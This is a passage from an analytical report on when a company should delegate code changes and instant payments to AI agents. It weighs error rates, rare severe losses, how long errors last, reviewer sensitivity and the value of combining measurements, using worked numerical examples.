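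Both studies use agents from 2025. Tasks were not assigned to agents at random in either study, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work people gave each agent. Kraishan's count may also include reverts of other changes to the same file. For code, it is therefore uncertain whether agents do better or worse than people, and an estimate from the company's own projects could well change its choice.

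Later evidence from one company is more reassuring but inconclusive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers whose company set out to double their output with AI. By April 2026 it had nearly done so, and the rates of reverts and later fixes had not risen. But each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The steady rates could therefore mean either that the work was no worse or that people were noticing a smaller share of the errors.

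### Rare severe errors

The average time lost to an error can depend almost entirely on a few severe errors. Suppose that of every 50 escaped errors, 49 lose 60 minutes each and one loses 30,000. The average is then about 659 minutes, of which 600 (30,000 / 50) come from that one error.

If delegating saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it breaks even when each extra error loses the company an average of 600 minutes. Delegating gains 16.2 minutes per task if severe errors are left out of the calculation, but loses 1.8 minutes if they are included. Whether the company should delegate therefore depends on severe errors, which happen about six times in 10,000 tasks.

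If 6 in 10,000 tasks contain a severe error, an audit of 500 random tasks would have only about a 26 percent chance of including one, so the company would most likely conclude that each error wastes an hour. Ruling out that rate would take about 5,000 audited tasks with no severe errors.

Limiting the damage is often easier than estimating it. If the company can ensure that no error takes up more than 3,000 minutes, for instance by keeping backups that the agent cannot delete, the severe errors add 60 minutes to the average instead of 600. The case for delegating then no longer depends on exactly how common they are.

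### How long errors last

An error often takes more work to correct the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price that affects ten orders a day, and correcting each order takes six minutes. The corrections take 60 minutes if somebody notices the error after one day and 600 minutes if somebody notices it after ten.

Half of the code fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. The errors that take longer to find are likely to be the serious ones.

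Finding an error quickly matters less when nobody can undo the action. In *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?*, Visions Federal Credit Union, a US lender, tells customers that such payments are final and that it cannot guarantee to recover the money. This applies to payments through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment system for US banks. PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* reports that the Federal Reserve gives banks extra time when they have reason to believe that the recipient isn't entitled to the money, but refused to add similar protection for mistaken or misdirected payments.

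### What reviewers catch and what gets fixed

The value of knowing a reviewer's sensitivity depends on how often the agent errs. Suppose a person makes errors in 2 percent of tasks, delegating with review saves 18 minutes per task, and each error wastes 600 minutes. The company can then accept up to three extra errors per 100 tasks, for an error rate of 5 percent. If the agent errs in 10 percent of tasks, the reviewer has to remove at least half of the errors, so an estimate that sensitivity is between 40 and 90 percent doesn't settle whether to delegate. If the agent errs in 4 percent, delegating is better than doing the work by hand even if the reviewer catches nothing, and sensitivity matters only for deciding whether to keep the reviewer.

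An agent may also fail to repair an error it finds. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents almost always checked their own work, and about 93 percent of the errors they reported were real, but they repaired only 49 percent of the faulty solutions they had correctly identified. If an agent errs in 10 percent of tasks, finds 80 percent of those errors and repairs half of what it finds, 6 percent of its tasks still end with an error, compared with 2 percent if it repaired everything it found. The company would have to give somebody else the errors that the agent found but didn't repair.

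Sensitivity can change when the agent or the review tool changes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them more accurate. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows in theory how better AI advice can reduce useful checking before the advice is good enough to replace that checking. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore retest its reviewers as well as the agent.

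### Code changes and payments

Suppose a company wants an agent to make easily reversible code changes and to pay suppliers by instant transfer. The two jobs need different measurements.

Delegating a code change saves an hour, and undoing a bad change takes two hours if the team notices within a day. The agent could then make 50 more errors per 100 changes than a person before delegating lost time overall, and no plausible estimate is that high. If errors typically last a month and take 40 hours to deal with, the limit falls to 2.5 extra errors per 100 changes. The measured differences between agents and people are close enough to that limit to leave the decision open. The company should therefore find out first how long errors last, because that determines whether it needs to measure the error rate.

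Suppose delegating a payment to an agent saves five minutes of staff time, worth $5, and the worst mistake sends $50,000 to the wrong account. One such mistake per 10,000 payments would cancel the saving, and the company would need about 30,000 payments without one to show that the rate was lower. If a person approves every payment over $500, the break-even rate for the remaining payments rises to one lost payment per 100, and about 300 payments without a loss would be enough.

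That cap doesn't protect the company against one mistake repeated many times. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a month of $500 each. If each payment has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, the company loses about $5,000 a month. If instead there is a 1 percent chance each month that the agent misreads a rule and sends every payment to the wrong account, the average loss is the same, but the company loses $500,000 in a bad month. Lijo's rule gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the average loss. A company that could not survive the bad month needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment.

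A program can enforce such limits, but it can't tell whether an invoice is reasonable. In *AllPath* (2026), a live trading agent ran first with human approval and then without it. The automatic checks rejected nothing, but the person vetoed two proposals based on a view of the market. Two vetoes are very little evidence, and they may have been wrong, but they show that the person was judging something the program did not check. For payments, the company should measure how often the human approver catches a bad invoice before it is paid.

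For these two jobs, a sensible order would be:

| Priority | Reversible code changes | Instant payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How long errors last and what they cost | How large a loss can be |
| 2 | Errors by task type, compared with people's | What the reviewer catches before payment |
| 3 | What reviewers catch | Errors repeated across payments or shared with the reviewer |
| 4 | Repeated and shared errors | Errors by type of payment, compared with people's |
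| 5 | Severe errors, after excluding changes that nobody can undo | How long errors last |

For payments, the comparison with people ranks low partly because the company probably has records of its staff's past payment errors. If it doesn't, the comparison should rank higher. The duration of errors ranks last because finding a wrong payment quickly may not recover the money, although it can stop the agent from repeating the mistake.

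### The case against a single ranking

A general ranking of error estimates would often be wrong, because an estimate's value depends on what the company already knows. Once the company has measured something well, measuring it again adds little, however important the quantity is. The value also depends on the company's options. For example, if it holds payments for a day before sending them, payments become more like code changes, and finding errors quickly becomes valuable.

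Estimates can also be worthless separately and valuable together. Suppose delegating saves 18 minutes per task. The agent makes either one or four extra errors per 100, and an error costs either 100 or 700 minutes. Each possibility is equally likely, and the error rate and the cost are unrelated. Before measuring anything, the company expects to gain 8 minutes per task, so it delegates. Now suppose it gets bad news:

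- If it learns only that the error rate is four per 100, it still expects to gain 2 minutes.
- If it learns only that an error costs 700 minutes, it still expects to gain 0.5 minutes.
- If it learns both, it knows that delegating would lose 10 minutes, and it keeps the work.

The decision would change only if both numbers were known, and then only a quarter of the time. When it did change, it would save 10 minutes per task, so the average saving would be 2.5 minutes per task.

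Glynn and colleagues saw the same effect in their cancer model, which measured value in years of life, adjusted for health. Across all UK patients, learning just one of the two worthwhile inputs was worth 0.36 or 0.19 years of life each year, depending on the input, but learning both was worth 2.41. The researchers therefore rank the most valuable input first, recalculate the value of every other input in combination with it, and continue until adding another gains nothing.

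This is better than a fixed list, but it can stop too early. In the delegation example, both numbers have a value of zero at the first step, so a company that stopped there would never try them as a pair. With only half a dozen estimates, it can easily calculate the value of every pair. It should then subtract the cost of each measurement, since a modest gain from existing logs may be worth more than a larger one that takes thousands of expert reviews.
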